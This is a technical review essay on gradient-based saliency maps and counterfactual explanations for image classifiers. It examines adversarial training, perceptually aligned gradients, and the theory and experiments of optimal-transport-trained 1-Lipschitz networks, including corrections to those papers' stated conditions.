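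Another objection is that banks don't pick their formulas at random from all differentiable functions. Training produces some functions more often than others, and if we knew which, we might learn a good deal from a gradient. Günther and colleagues accept that everything depends on this prior knowledge. But nobody has described the set of functions that training an image network can produce, and adversarial examples are evidence that these functions can change quickly over short distances.

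The law-school counterfactuals changed the race of every black student. I read the theorems as showing that concluding the network would treat other black students the same way requires assuming that it behaves regularly between the students tested. Without that assumption, no number of such counterfactuals is enough, because a differentiable function can be built to behave as required around each tested student and differently elsewhere. The assumption may well be right for a small network with three inputs, but someone has to justify it.

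By this definition, an explanation that depends on the input and the data but not on the classifier is trivial, because every candidate function would have the same explanation. Any transport counterfactual computed from the true labels alone is therefore trivial.

### Gradients after adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network's behaviour more regular near real images. At each training step, an attack alters the image, within a fixed limit, to increase the network's error as much as possible, and the network then learns from the altered image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, noticed that the gradients of networks trained this way follow edges and other features that matter to human viewers, whereas the gradients of standard networks looked like noise.

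Changing an image's pixels to maximise a class's score normally gives a grainy version of the original, but with an adversarially trained network it gives a picture that resembles the class. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) shows that such pictures can also be obtained with randomized smoothing, another way to make a classifier robust, which combines its predictions on many noisy copies of the input. Conversely, *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) reports that networks trained directly to have gradients that look right to people became more robust to attacks.

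*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, pointed out that for some years the evidence that people could read these gradients came mostly from looking at pictures. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate saliency maps from 1 to 5. On whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision, the average rating was 2.08 for standard networks and 2.99 for adversarially trained ones. On whether it made the student trust the classification, the averages were 2.02 and 3.08. Adversarially trained networks whose internal feature maps were also blurred scored 3.33 and 3.14 on the two questions.

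Bhusal and colleagues also tested faithfulness by removing the pixels ranked highest in a map and measuring how much the network's accuracy fell. A larger fall means a more faithful map. With adversarial training, the plain gradient's score went from 0.22 to 0.21 on pictures of clothing and from 0.20 to 0.23 on small colour photographs, and it stayed at 0.13 on a ten-class part of ImageNet. So adversarial training made the maps much easier to read but hardly more faithful. The students' trust is also a poor guide to the networks' quality, because adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from about 90 to 80 per cent on the clothing and the small photographs, the two datasets in the survey.

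Adversarial training can make gradients more sensible by changing the classifier, without changing how faithfully the gradient describes it. Suppose all real inputs lie on the line x₂ = 0, with one class on each side of x₁ = 0. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 5x₂ then classify every real input identically. At (1, 0), the gradient of x₁ points along the line, and the decision boundary is 1 away. The gradient of x₁ + 5x₂ points mostly off the line, and that score's boundary is only about 0.2 away. Both gradients describe their scores perfectly, but a person who knows the data would find only the gradient of x₁ sensible. Adversarial training favors x₁ because small changes to the input do not flip its classification.

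### Competing accounts of why the gradients become legible

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the change occurs because a robust network cannot rely on patterns too faint for people to notice, since an attack can reverse them within the allowed limit. The patterns it still uses are closer to the ones people use. This suggests that more robustness should make gradients look better, or at least no worse.

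Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that gradients look right when a network is robust to changes that lead away from real images but still sensitive to changes along them, as in the example of x₁ and x₁ + 5x₂. Under three methods of training for robustness, their measure of alignment rose to a peak as robustness increased and then fell. Excessively robust networks also lost accuracy, presumably because they had become insensitive to differences that separate the classes. The simpler account does not easily explain this peak. But they measured alignment by comparing the gradient with the direction in which images become more probable according to a model of the data, not by asking people to judge the similarity, so the explanation they favour is partly built into the measure.

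In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) studied what goes wrong in standard networks, using images made of two blocks, only one of which held information about the class. The gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, because the informative block varied from image to image. Shah et al. call this feature leakage and prove that it occurs in a simplified version of the problem, for very wide networks with one hidden layer. The gradients of robust networks did not show this problem.

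Even with feature leakage, the gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes. For an applicant without debts, the derivative of the score with respect to debt is −0.8, although debt contributed nothing to the score. Similarly, drawing part of a digit in the empty block might well change the network's answer. A large derivative shows only what the network would respond to, so it is a mistake to infer from it what the network used in this image.

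*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mundane explanation for part of the effect. The usual attack may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount ε. On a linear score, its worst effect is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training against it favours a small sum. Suppose two features carry the class signal with strengths 1 and 0.5, and we want the weighted signal to equal 1. The weights with the smallest absolute sum are (1, 0), which ignore the weaker feature. If the attack's Euclidean length is limited instead, the best weights are (0.8, 0.4), which use both. The paper proves a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the number of units grow and the attack's limit shrinks at a suitable rate, a method closely related to adversarial training selects an optimal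 classifier that balances a small average sum of absolute derivatives against low complexity.

Their experiments on much deeper networks agree with the theorem. Training against the per-pixel attack made gradients sparser (more of their entries were close to zero), while training against the Euclidean attack did not. These saliency maps therefore look clean partly because of the kind of attack the researchers chose. The theorem does not cover whether the remaining pixels are the ones a person would pick, although Lunk and colleagues present it as an explanation of that too. Sparsity also can't fully explain why the maps are recognisable, since randomized smoothing produces recognisable pictures without the per-pixel attack.

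Evidence is mixed on the broader idea that robust networks judge images more as people do. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that two families of image networks, CLIP and DINO, judged image similarity more as people do after being trained for robustness. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested classification instead. They generated 1,008 images on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The classifiers matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority of the other participants matched them at least 85 per cent of the time.

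The classifiers' figures look worse than they are because the two classifiers behind an image always chose different labels. Exactly one of them agreed with any given person, so the average had to be close to 50 per cent. The result still shows that people did not consistently agree with any one of the four. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that they had not used to make the images, which gives a fairer comparison. These agreed with participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The classifiers' boundaries therefore differ from people's in places that matter for counterfactuals, even if their gradients follow the edges of objects.

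Some newer methods use robust networks to improve counterfactuals for images. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) measures the size of a change by its effect on activations inside adversarially trained networks instead of by Euclidean distance between pixels. This discourages the faint patterns that usually flip a standard classifier's prediction. But if the classifier responds most strongly to such a pattern, the counterfactual will look more sensible partly because it leaves the pattern out.

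## When the gradient points along the transport plan

A classifier's gradient is connected to a pairing of the two classes when its score solves the dual form of the optimal transport problem, in which one searches for a function instead of a plan. Most classifiers have no such connection.

### The largest gap in mean score

Let A and B be two classes, and define the gap of a score as its mean over A minus its mean over B. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the largest gap of any 1-Lipschitz score equals the smallest average distance of any transport plan from A to B. A 1-Lipschitz score with this largest gap is called a potential.

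Half of this is easy to prove. A transport plan gives every input its full weight, so the gap in mean score equals the average of f(x) − f(z) over the pairs (x, z) in the plan. Because f is 1-Lipschitz, each difference is at most the distance between x and z. The gap therefore can't exceed the average distance, for any such f and any plan. It is harder to prove that the largest gap equals the smallest average distance, and we accept that here without proof.

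In the four-point example, A contained 0 and 3, and B contained 4 and 10. The score f(x) = 3.5 − x has a mean of 2 over A and −3.5 over B, a gap of 5.5. Both pairings also have an average distance of 5.5. Since no gap can exceed any average distance, the score must be a potential and both pairings must be optimal.

Adding a constant to a potential leaves the gap unchanged, so the dual problem does not determine where the score is zero. To obtain a classifier, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues centre the potential so that its means over the two classes are equally far from zero (*Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, 2020). In the four-point example this gives 4.25 − x, which misclassifies the point at 4. A different constant fixes this example, but sometimes no constant works.

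### A slope of 1 between partners

Suppose f is a potential and the plan is optimal. Then the average of f(x) − f(z) over the plan's pairs equals the average distance between x and z. No difference can exceed the distance for its pair, so the two must be equal for every pair, except possibly for pairs with a total weight of zero. For example, if x and z are 5 apart, the score falls by exactly 5 from x to z.

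The score must also fall at a constant rate. It can fall by at most 2 over the first two units and by at most 3 over the remaining three, so it falls by 5 in total only if it falls by the full amount on both parts. The same holds wherever the line is split, so the score has a slope of −1 all the way from x to z.

If f has a gradient at x, this determines it completely. The gradient of a 1-Lipschitz function has a length of at most 1, and here its component in the direction of z is −1. Only one such vector exists:

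∇f(x) = (x − z) / ‖x − z‖.

The gradient has length 1 and lies along the line between an input and its partner under the transport plan. We can reach the partner from an input in A by moving against the gradient, and from an input in B by moving with it.

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues proved a version of this result in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) for networks that compare real images with generated ones. An input may have several partners under an optimal plan, but the gradient formula implies that they all lie in the same direction, on a single half-line starting at the input (*Primal-Dual Wasserstein GAN*, 2018).

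In the earlier example, each class occupied two opposite corners of a square, so each input in A had possible partners in two perpendicular directions. The potential falls at slope 1 in both directions. A gradient with a component of −1 in each would have length √2, but the gradient of a 1-Lipschitz function has length at most 1. The potential must therefore have a kink, and no gradient, at each of these corners.

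### A potential can be a poor classifier

For the two Gaussian classes of healthy and ill people, the potential is easy to find. Let ill people be the class with positive scores. The optimal plans move people along the blood pressure axis, so the potential is

f(x) = x₁ − 1,

after centring. Its gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, in exact agreement with the transport plan. But this is just the best classifier that uses blood pressure alone. It classifies only 84.1 per cent of people correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent for the best classifier that also uses age.

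The dual objective increases with the difference between the class means but does not depend on how much the scores vary within each class. The potential's class means are 2 apart, and its standard deviation within each class is 1. If we rescale the best classifier's score to slope 1, its means are only 1.56 apart, but its standard deviation within each class is 0.47, so the two classes overlap much less.

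A healthy person whose age is one standard deviation above average and whose blood pressure is normal for that age is at (0.8, 1). The potential gives this person a score of −0.2, so raising blood pressure by 0.2 is enough to reach the boundary. A person at the resulting point, (1, 1), is still about 85 times as likely to be healthy as ill. The counterfactual moves in the direction of the transport plan, but the boundary is poorly placed, because the new prediction just beyond it is almost certainly wrong.

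Serrurier and colleagues found the same weakness on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. A curved line easily separates the crescents, but the potential's scores for them overlapped.

### Adding a hinge term

They therefore added a penalty for inputs on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Let y be 1 for the class that should have positive scores and −1 for the other. Training minimises

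mean of f over the negative class − mean of f over the positive class + λ × mean of max(0, m − y f(x))

over 1-Lipschitz functions. The first two terms are the dual transport objective with its sign reversed. The last is the hinge term, in which m is the margin and λ the weight of the penalty. It is zero for an input whose score is on the correct side by at least m, and otherwise it grows with the shortfall. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier and colleagues call a network trained this way an OTNN, or transport-trained network.

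The hinge term has no effect on inputs that already have the required margin, but the transport terms keep pushing the scores of those inputs apart. Serrurier and colleagues point out that if the margin is so large that no input reaches it, and the classes are equally common, the hinge term only duplicates the transport objective.

For the Gaussian classes, we can calculate what the penalty does to a linear score with slope at most 1:

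| λ | Margin | Angle between gradient and original transport direction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0° | 84.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 14° | 88.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 27° | 93.4% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 32° | 94.6% |
| Best possible classifier | | 39° | 95.2% |

The best 1-Lipschitz function may be nonlinear, so a network could do somewhat better on the objective than a linear score. Among linear scores, using age makes the classifier more accurate, but each gain in accuracy turns the gradient further away from the plan that pairs the original classes. With a margin of 1, the angle reaches only 29 degrees even when λ is very large.

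### The plan that the hinge produces

Serrurier and colleagues show that training with the hinge term is still the dual of a transport problem, but a different one. When the classes are equally common, the new problem lets each input count more than once, up to 1 + λ/2 times. Every extra unit of weight that the plan moves reduces its total cost by 2m. (Both papers print the theorem with this amount added instead of subtracted, although the 2020 paper has the right sign in a later proof.)

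A small example shows how this changes the partners. Class A has two inputs at 0 and one at 4, and class B has one at 2 and two at 6. In order along the line, the classes are A, A, B, A, B, B. The potential is a constant minus x, as in the four-point example, so it misclassifies at least one input whichever constant we choose. An optimal plan sends one input from 0 to 2, the other from 0 to 6, and the input at 4 to 6, for a total distance of 10.

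With an added hinge term of margin 0.5, inputs may count twice only if λ is at least 2. If the inputs at 4 and 2 each count twice, both inputs at 0 can move to 2, and the doubled input at 4 can move to 6. This replaces one move of length 6 with two of length 2. The total distance is 8, and subtracting 1 for the extra unit of weight leaves 7. For any λ above 2, the optimal scores are 1.5 at 0, −0.5 at 2, 0.5 at 4 and −1.5 at 6, and the classifier makes no errors.

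The proof about slopes also works for the reweighted plan. At the optimum, the score again falls by exactly the distance between any two partners, so the gradient again points along the line between them. This is the first result in the 2022 paper. For an input x in the positive class, the partner in the reweighted plan is at x − t∇f(x) for some t ≥ 0. For an input in the negative class, the same formula holds with t ≤ 0.

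In the Gaussian case, most people whom the potential misclassifies are either old and healthy or young and ill. Giving them more weight makes the healthy population older and the ill population younger, so a plan that moves one to the other lowers age on average as well as raising blood pressure. The original transport plan did not change age, the suppressor variable.

The two plans can be the same. In the four-point example, the score 3.5 − x separates the classes with a margin of 0.5 on both sides, so the hinge term is zero. No function has a larger gap, so this score is optimal with or without the penalty, and its gradient points along the plan between the original classes. The hinge term is positive for the original potential only when that potential fails to separate the classes with the required margin, which is also when we need the term.

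### From the input to the boundary

The second result in the 2022 paper concerns the point

x − f(x)∇f(x).

Serrurier and colleagues prove that it lies on the decision boundary, and then that it is the nearest such point. Their argument starts with an input x that has a positive score and whose partner z has a negative score.

1. From x to z, the score falls by 1 for every unit of distance, and the direction of travel is −∇f(x).
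2. The score starts at f(x) and ends below zero, so it reaches zero after a distance of exactly f(x). The point above is therefore on the boundary.
3. Because f is 1-Lipschitz, no boundary point can be closer to x than f(x). The point is therefore a nearest one.
4. If another boundary point were equally near, the score would also fall at slope 1 towards that one. The gradient would then have to point away from both, which is impossible, so the nearest point is unique.

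The same formula works for an input with a negative score, since both signs change. For a general network, the distance to the boundary depends on how much the gradient changes along the way. Here the gradient is constant between the input and its partner, so one step is exact and an algorithm such as DeepFool needs no further corrections.

The two kinds of counterfactual coincide in the sense that the local counterfactual is the first part of the path to the transport counterfactual. Serrurier and colleagues call the boundary point an adversarial example, by which they mean the nearest point with a different prediction, whatever its true label. The proof does not show that a person looking at an image at or just beyond that point would agree with the new prediction.

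They state the result for classes that do not overlap, under conditions meant to guarantee that the network makes no errors. The steps above require only the weaker condition that the input and its partner have scores of opposite signs. This can hold for most pairs even if the classes overlap, which may be why the formula also seemed to work for overlapping classes in their experiments.

### The margin and the weight of the penalty

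The 2022 paper says that the optimal network makes no errors if m < 2ε, where ε is the distance between the nearest inputs of different classes, but this condition cannot be right. For both of these inputs to have the full margin, the score must fall from m to −m over a distance of ε, and a 1-Lipschitz function can do that only if m ≤ ε/2. The printed condition allows margins almost four times this limit.

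The 2020 paper states the condition differently, with a margin of 1, classes more than 2ε apart, and a score whose slope may be as high as 1/ε. Multiplying this score by ε makes it 1-Lipschitz with margin ε, so twice the margin is less than the separation, as expected. The factor of 2 seems to be on the wrong side in the later paper, and *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of that paper's co-authors, repeats the later version.

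The difference affects the result. In the example with six inputs, the classes are 2 apart, so the printed condition allows any margin below 4. With a margin of 3.5, the optimal score is 3 − x, up to a small constant, for every positive λ. This score misclassifies the inputs 2 and 4, because the margin is so large that the hinge term reduces to the transport objective.

Serrurier and colleagues state that well-separated classes give zero hinge loss for every weight λ ≥ 0. But setting λ to zero removes the penalty, and their own two-moons figure shows that the resulting classifier can be poor. In the six-input example, any λ below 2 leaves at least one error. Their proof assumes that extra weight never helps if every pair is more than 2m apart, because moving it adds more to the objective than it subtracts. But extra weight can also shorten the distance that other weight moves, as it did for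 the input that no longer had to move from 0 to 6.

They also claim that, with the right scaling, the optimal score is a potential for the original classes. The same example refutes this, because the score that separates the classes has a smaller gap in means than the potential does. Both claims hold if we also assume that some potential already has the required margin.

The result about the boundary still holds for a finite dataset with 2m ≤ ε, because a large enough λ always produces a score without errors, and the four steps then apply. But how large λ must be depends on the data, and a larger λ lets the plan reweight the classes more freely.

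### Points without a gradient

The proofs also assume that the score has a gradient at the input. A 1-Lipschitz function has a gradient everywhere except on a set of points with zero volume. If the inputs have a probability density, they almost never fall in that set. But a training set is finite, so it also has zero volume, and the function may lack a gradient at every training input.

Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, give the simplest case. One class consists of the point 0 and the other of the point 1. One optimal potential is flat up to 0 and falls at slope 1 afterwards, so it has no gradient at 0, the input we want to explain. Other optimal potentials do have a gradient there, and training would have to find one of those.

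More data does not always help. Suppose class A fills a horizontal line in the plane and class B fills two parallel lines, one a unit above it and one a unit below. The transport plan moves half of A's weight up and half down. The potential falls at slope 1 in both directions, so it has a kink at every input in A. This could matter for photographs, since real images occupy a very thin part of the space of possible images. A network may smooth out the kink, but its gradient there then depends on details of the network that the theorem does not cover.

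### Trained networks and new inputs

The theorem applies to the optimal 1-Lipschitz function, while training finds a good one among those the network can represent. To make a slope of 1 attainable, Serrurier and colleagues keep the weight matrices close to orthonormal, so that the layers preserve lengths. They also replace ReLU units, which lose part of the gradient, with units that sort pairs of values.

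An approximate optimum still gives some information about directions. Suppose two partners are 10 apart and a trained score falls by 9 between them. The slope along the line averages 0.9, and wherever it equals 0.9, the gradient is at most 26 degrees from the line. But the slope at the input itself may be far from the average. The score could even rise for a short stretch before falling, in which case its gradient at the input would point the wrong way.

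Korotin and colleagues tested how closely trained networks approximate a potential. They used known 1-Lipschitz functions to construct pairs of distributions, including distributions of small images, with a known exact plan and gradient. None of the training methods computed the transport distance accurately in high dimensions, but many gave a meaningful approximation of the gradient. This is encouraging for explanations, which rely on the gradient and not on the total distance. But the objectives they tested had no hinge term, so the result applies to transport-trained networks only by analogy.

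The plan also may not cover a new input. The slope must be 1 on the lines between partners, but elsewhere it only has to be at most 1. If we apply the theorem to the finite training set, a new photograph will almost certainly lie on none of these lines. If we apply it to the whole population that the photographs come from, the new one is covered, but the network has only been trained on a sample of that population.

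Earlier work on image generators ran into a similar problem. Gulrajani and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the gradient's length towards 1 on lines between randomly paired real and generated images. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) objects that a length of 1 is proven only for pairs from an optimal plan, and that random pairs very likely lie outside it. Transport-trained networks avoid this problem because their layers enforce the 1-Lipschitz limit directly.

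### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the network computes one score for each class, and training separates each class from all the others together. Each score therefore has its own transport problem, between its class and a mixture of the rest. For a picture of a 3, the gradient of the score for 3 points away from a partner that could be any other digit, so it isn't a counterfactual for 8 in particular.

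The step to the boundary changes as well, because the network picks the class with the highest score. Suppose an image has a score of 3 for its own class and −1 for the only serious rival. A step of length 3 against the gradient of its own class score brings that score to zero, but the prediction changes where the two scores are equal. They become equal after 2 units if the rival score rises at slope 1 along the way, and after 4 if it stays constant. Serrurier and colleagues therefore guarantee a distance of only half the difference between the two highest scores, which is 2 here.

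The later experiments with many classes change the loss again, giving more weight to rival classes with high scores. The mixture of rivals on the other side then depends on the network's outputs. The theorems about two fixed classes do not apply to this loss without a further argument, which the 2022 paper does not give.

### How far away the partner is

Even under ideal conditions, the gradient gives only the direction of the partner. The score at the input gives the distance to the boundary, and the partner is at least that far away, but neither the gradient nor the score shows how much further it is. In the four-point example, the input at 0 has a score of 3.5, and the boundary is at 3.5. The score is the same whether the partner is at 4 or 10.

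When the cost is plain distance, the potential does not determine the partner's position. Under squared distance, it gives the whole displacement if the first class has a density. With half the squared distance as the cost, *{ Euclidean, Metric, and Wasserstein } Gradient Flows* (2016) gives the partner as x − ∇φ(x), where φ is the potential. *Adversarial Computation of Optimal Transport Maps* (2019) gives a similar formula for other strictly convex costs. For the Gaussian classes, ∇φ is (−2, 0) for every healthy person, which gives both the direction and the distance of 2. But such a potential is generally not 1-Lipschitz, so its value, unlike that of the potential for plain distance, is not a lower bound on the distance to a change of class.

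One can try to recover the partner in a separate step. *A new method for determining Wasserstein 1 optimal transport maps* (2022) proposes a way to obtain a transport map from the potential when transport is measured by plain distance. In their first experiments, Serrurier and colleagues doubled the step to the boundary, which assumes that the boundary always lies halfway to the partner. Doubling works for the input at 3 in the four-point example, because the score is 0.5 and the doubled step ends at 4. From 0, the doubled step ends at 7, where class B has no member. An image made by lengthening the step is therefore not a transport counterfactual in the strict sense, even if the direction is right.

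The gradient also doesn't generally point to the nearest member of the other class. Fel describes the counterfactual as "the closest real point belonging to a different class". The 2022 paper is more precise and calls the partner the closest on average over the whole pairing. The nearest member and the partner can lie in different directions. In one example, class A contains (0, 0) and (2, 0), and class B contains (2, 1) and (0, 3). The nearest member of B to (0, 0) is (2, 1), at a distance of 2.24. But (2, 1) is only 1 away from (2, 0), and the optimal plan pairs those two, which sends (0, 0) straight up to (0, 3), a distance of 3. A potential can separate these classes with a margin of 0.5, so the hinge changes nothing. If an optimal score has a gradient at (0, 0), the counterfactual direction there is straight up, 63 degrees away from the direction of (2, 1).

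## Experiments with networks trained on the transport objective

The theorems describe an ideal network, but Serrurier and colleagues also trained real ones on four image datasets and compared them with standard networks. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and one network predicts 22 yes-or-no labels for each face, such as "smiling" or "moustache". The third dataset contains images of cats and dogs, and the fourth is ImageNet, with about a million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

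Each standard network has the same number of layers and units as its transport-trained counterpart. But it has no limit on its slope, uses ReLU units and minimises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is high when the correct class gets a low probability. The comparison therefore changes both the architecture and the objective. The experiments do not include a 1-Lipschitz network trained with cross-entropy, which would have shown how much the transport objective contributes. This matters because an earlier study, which Serrurier and colleagues cite, had already reported better explanation scores for 1-Lipschitz networks trained without that objective.

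### How the layers stay 1-Lipschitz

A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W scales it by different factors in different directions. The singular values of W are these factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz if none of them exceeds 1. Dividing W by its largest singular value guarantees this, but usually leaves the other factors below 1. Ten layers that each scale a direction by 0.8 would reduce the slope in that direction to 0.11, but the theorems require a slope of 1 between partners.

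Serrurier and colleagues therefore add Björck's algorithm, which repeatedly replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Each step turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.8 becomes 0.944 and then 0.995. Training takes three to six times as long as it does for a standard network, but the trained network runs about as fast.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) warns about an error in the division step. Programs often estimate the largest singular value with the power method, which approaches it from below. If a program stops too early, it divides by too small a number and leaves the layer's Lipschitz constant slightly above 1. For a plain matrix, Björck's algorithm corrects small errors of this kind, turning a singular value of 1.05 into 0.996, but networks that rely on the division alone don't get this correction.

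### Many scores in one network

In the first version of the loss for several classes, every rival class counted equally. The resulting network classified only 72.2 per cent of the clothing pictures correctly, compared with 88.5 per cent for the standard network. The newer loss weights each rival by the exponential of α times its score. On ImageNet α is 200, so a rival whose score is 0.02 higher than another's gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight. With α at 10, accuracy on clothing rose to 88.6 per cent, though Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge that the network became less robust. The new weighting also takes the loss further from the case of two fixed classes that the theorems assume.

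The margin for ImageNet is only 0.05. Serrurier and colleagues did not rescale these images to values between 0 and 1, so the values presumably span about 255 brightness levels. On that scale, changing one colour value of one pixel by one level moves the image a distance of 1. The hinge term therefore requires almost no distance between an image and the decision boundary.

Computing several scores in one network creates another problem, even for CelebA, where every label has just two classes. If all the layers are 1-Lipschitz, including the last, the vector of scores cannot change by more than the distance the input moves. Two scores can then both have gradients of length 1 only if the gradients are perpendicular. If c is the cosine of the angle between them, a step of length 1 in the direction halfway between them changes the pair of scores by √(1 + c), which exceeds the limit of 1 if c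 is positive. If c is negative, a step of length 1 along the difference of the gradients also exceeds the limit.

The transport directions for "heavy makeup" and "wearing lipstick" are unlikely to be perpendicular. The gradients could still point in the right directions, but at least one would need a norm below 1. Its step x − f(x)∇f(x) would then fall short of the boundary. With a constant slope of 0.5, for example, the step covers only a quarter of the distance.

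### Accuracy

On ImageNet, the transport-trained network classified 67 per cent of the test images correctly, or 70 per cent with twice the parameters, compared with 75 per cent for the standard network. On cats and dogs, the transport-trained network reached 96 per cent and the standard network 98 per cent. Serrurier and colleagues describe the results as comparable and say that their networks match the state of the art on large problems. The claim to match the state of the art is too strong for ImageNet, since their comparison includes networks with more than 85 per cent accuracy.

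The CelebA experiments measure sensitivity (the share of faces with a feature in which the network detects it) and specificity (the share of faces without the feature that the network classifies correctly). Averaged over the 22 labels, both are just over 80 per cent for the transport-trained network. The standard network averages 76 per cent sensitivity and 94 per cent specificity.

The main comparison of explanations uses only one CelebA label, moustache (Serrurier and colleagues say that the others gave similar results). About 4 per cent of the test faces have a moustache. The standard network detects 47 per cent of them and wrongly labels 1 per cent of the other faces as having one. The transport-trained network detects 86 per cent but wrongly labels 24 per cent of the others, so about seven in eight of the faces it labels as having a moustache have none. A different threshold would change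 this balance, but it would also move the decision boundary that the counterfactuals are meant to reach.

### Fidelity and stability

To measure the fidelity of a saliency map, Serrurier and colleagues divide an image into a grid, replace a random fifth of its cells with zeros or random values, and record how much the score falls. They repeat this with other cells. Fidelity is the correlation between the falls and the total importance that the map gives to the replaced cells. A fidelity of 1 would mean that the map predicts the falls perfectly, apart from their scale.

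To measure stability, they perturb the image slightly and compare the saliency map's pixel rankings before and after. The score is one minus the rank correlation, so a lower score means greater stability. They also measure the distance between the saliency map and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image. A small distance is supposed to show that the plain gradient contains little noise.

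In each cell below, the transport-trained network comes first and the standard network second.

| Images | Fidelity, random values | Fidelity, zeros | Stability (lower is better) | Distance from SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.156 / −0.001 | 0.246 / 0.034 | 0.59 / 0.91 | 0.0075 / 0.070 |
| Moustache | 0.244 / 0.052 | 0.325 / 0.082 | 0.51 / 0.77 | 0.00031 / 0.14 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 / 0.080 | 0.121 / 0.079 | 0.58 / 0.69 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ / 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
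| ImageNet | 0.240 / 0.004 | 0.147 / 0.049 | 0.60 / 0.74 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ / 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The transport-trained network does better in every cell, but by very different amounts. With random values, its advantage in fidelity is large on ImageNet and tiny on cats and dogs. Even the 0.240 on ImageNet is a weak correlation, with the map accounting for roughly 6 per cent of the variation in how much the score falls. The stability figure of 0.60 means that the rank correlation is only 0.40 after a small disturbance.

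The standard network's gradient can still be accurate for small changes even if its fidelity is near zero. Replacing a fifth of an image is a large change, so fidelity measures how far from the original image the gradient still describes the network's behavior. Limiting the network's slope could plausibly extend that range, whatever the training objective.

The distances between the saliency maps and SmoothGrad are hard to interpret. The transport-trained network's distance is about 9 times smaller than the standard network's on clothing and about 450 times smaller on the moustache label. On cats and dogs and on ImageNet, both networks' distances are very small and differ by little more than 10 per cent. Serrurier and colleagues conclude that the saliency map of a transport-trained network is equivalent to SmoothGrad. But on ImageNet, SmoothGrad's fidelity on that network is 0.001 with random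 values, compared with 0.240 for the saliency map, so the two cannot be interchangeable even though the distance between them is small.

Other tests in the appendix are less favourable. One removes pixels in order of importance and tracks how the score falls, and another adds them to a blank image in the same order. On CelebA, the saliency map ranked second of six explanation methods for removal on the transport-trained network, down from first on the standard network, and last for adding on both. On clothing, it ranked fourth in both tests on the transport-trained network, up from fifth for removal and last for adding on the standard one.

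Serrurier and colleagues also trained a network on Shah, Jain and Netrapalli's images, which combine an informative and an uninformative block. The uninformative block contained 16.8 per cent of the most important fifth of pixels, compared with earlier figures of 47.5 per cent for a standard network and 16.7 per cent for an adversarially trained one. The transport objective had no clear advantage over adversarial training in this test.

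### Agreement with human attention

The ClickMe data record which parts of about 200,000 ImageNet photographs people consider important for recognising the object. A network's agreement with people is the average rank correlation between its saliency maps and the human maps, divided by the agreement between people. The transport-trained network scored 0.54, and the larger version 0.57. A standard ResNet50 scored 0.33, and a version that other researchers had trained to match the human maps scored 0.44. Serrurier and colleagues report that, of more than 100 networks tested, theirs agreed best with people.

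This is their most impressive result, and the gap is too large to dismiss. An adversarially trained ResNet50 scored only 0.33, so robustness training does not automatically produce this agreement. However, that network's accuracy was 74.8 per cent, only slightly below the standard network's 76.0, which suggests its adversarial training was mild. A strongly robust network would have been a better comparison.

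Serrurier and colleagues infer that their networks rely less on spurious correlations. The human maps cannot establish this, because they record where people look for evidence, not how the network would respond if that evidence changed. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map of it should differ from the human maps. The human maps also don't show how the pixels would have to change to alter the classification. A saliency map may highlight a dog's face, as people do, while the signed gradient at those pixels points towards something that looks nothing like another animal.

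### The counterfactual images

Serrurier and colleagues produce counterfactual images by moving an image along the gradient. For example, a handwritten 0 becomes a 5, and a closed mouth opens. They notice that eye colour and nose size change most when a cat becomes a dog, and infer that the classifier mainly uses these features instead of a full concept of a cat. If they are right, the counterfactuals are useful here because they reveal a shortcut in the classifier.

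The experiments go past the decision boundary, using 10 times the theoretical step to open or close a mouth and 5, 10 or 20 times the step to add a moustache. If the score fell at slope 1 all the way, a tenfold step would take it from 1 to −9. Some of the increase in step size may compensate for gradient norms below 1, but the paper does not report those norms or the scores of the altered images.

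A visible moustache after a twentyfold step is evidence about the gradient's direction but not about the boundary's position. The published images therefore do not show whether a person would notice the change at the boundary, where the local counterfactual lies. If that change is too faint to see, the local counterfactual is still an adversarial example.

Serrurier and colleagues judge the images by eye. They find the gradients less clear on ImageNet and state in the appendix that their model does not produce significant counterfactual explanations there. They suggest that a transport plan may be hard to define for each pair of 1,000 classes. The human-attention result also comes from ImageNet, so close agreement with people about where to look evidently does not guarantee a useful direction for changing the image.

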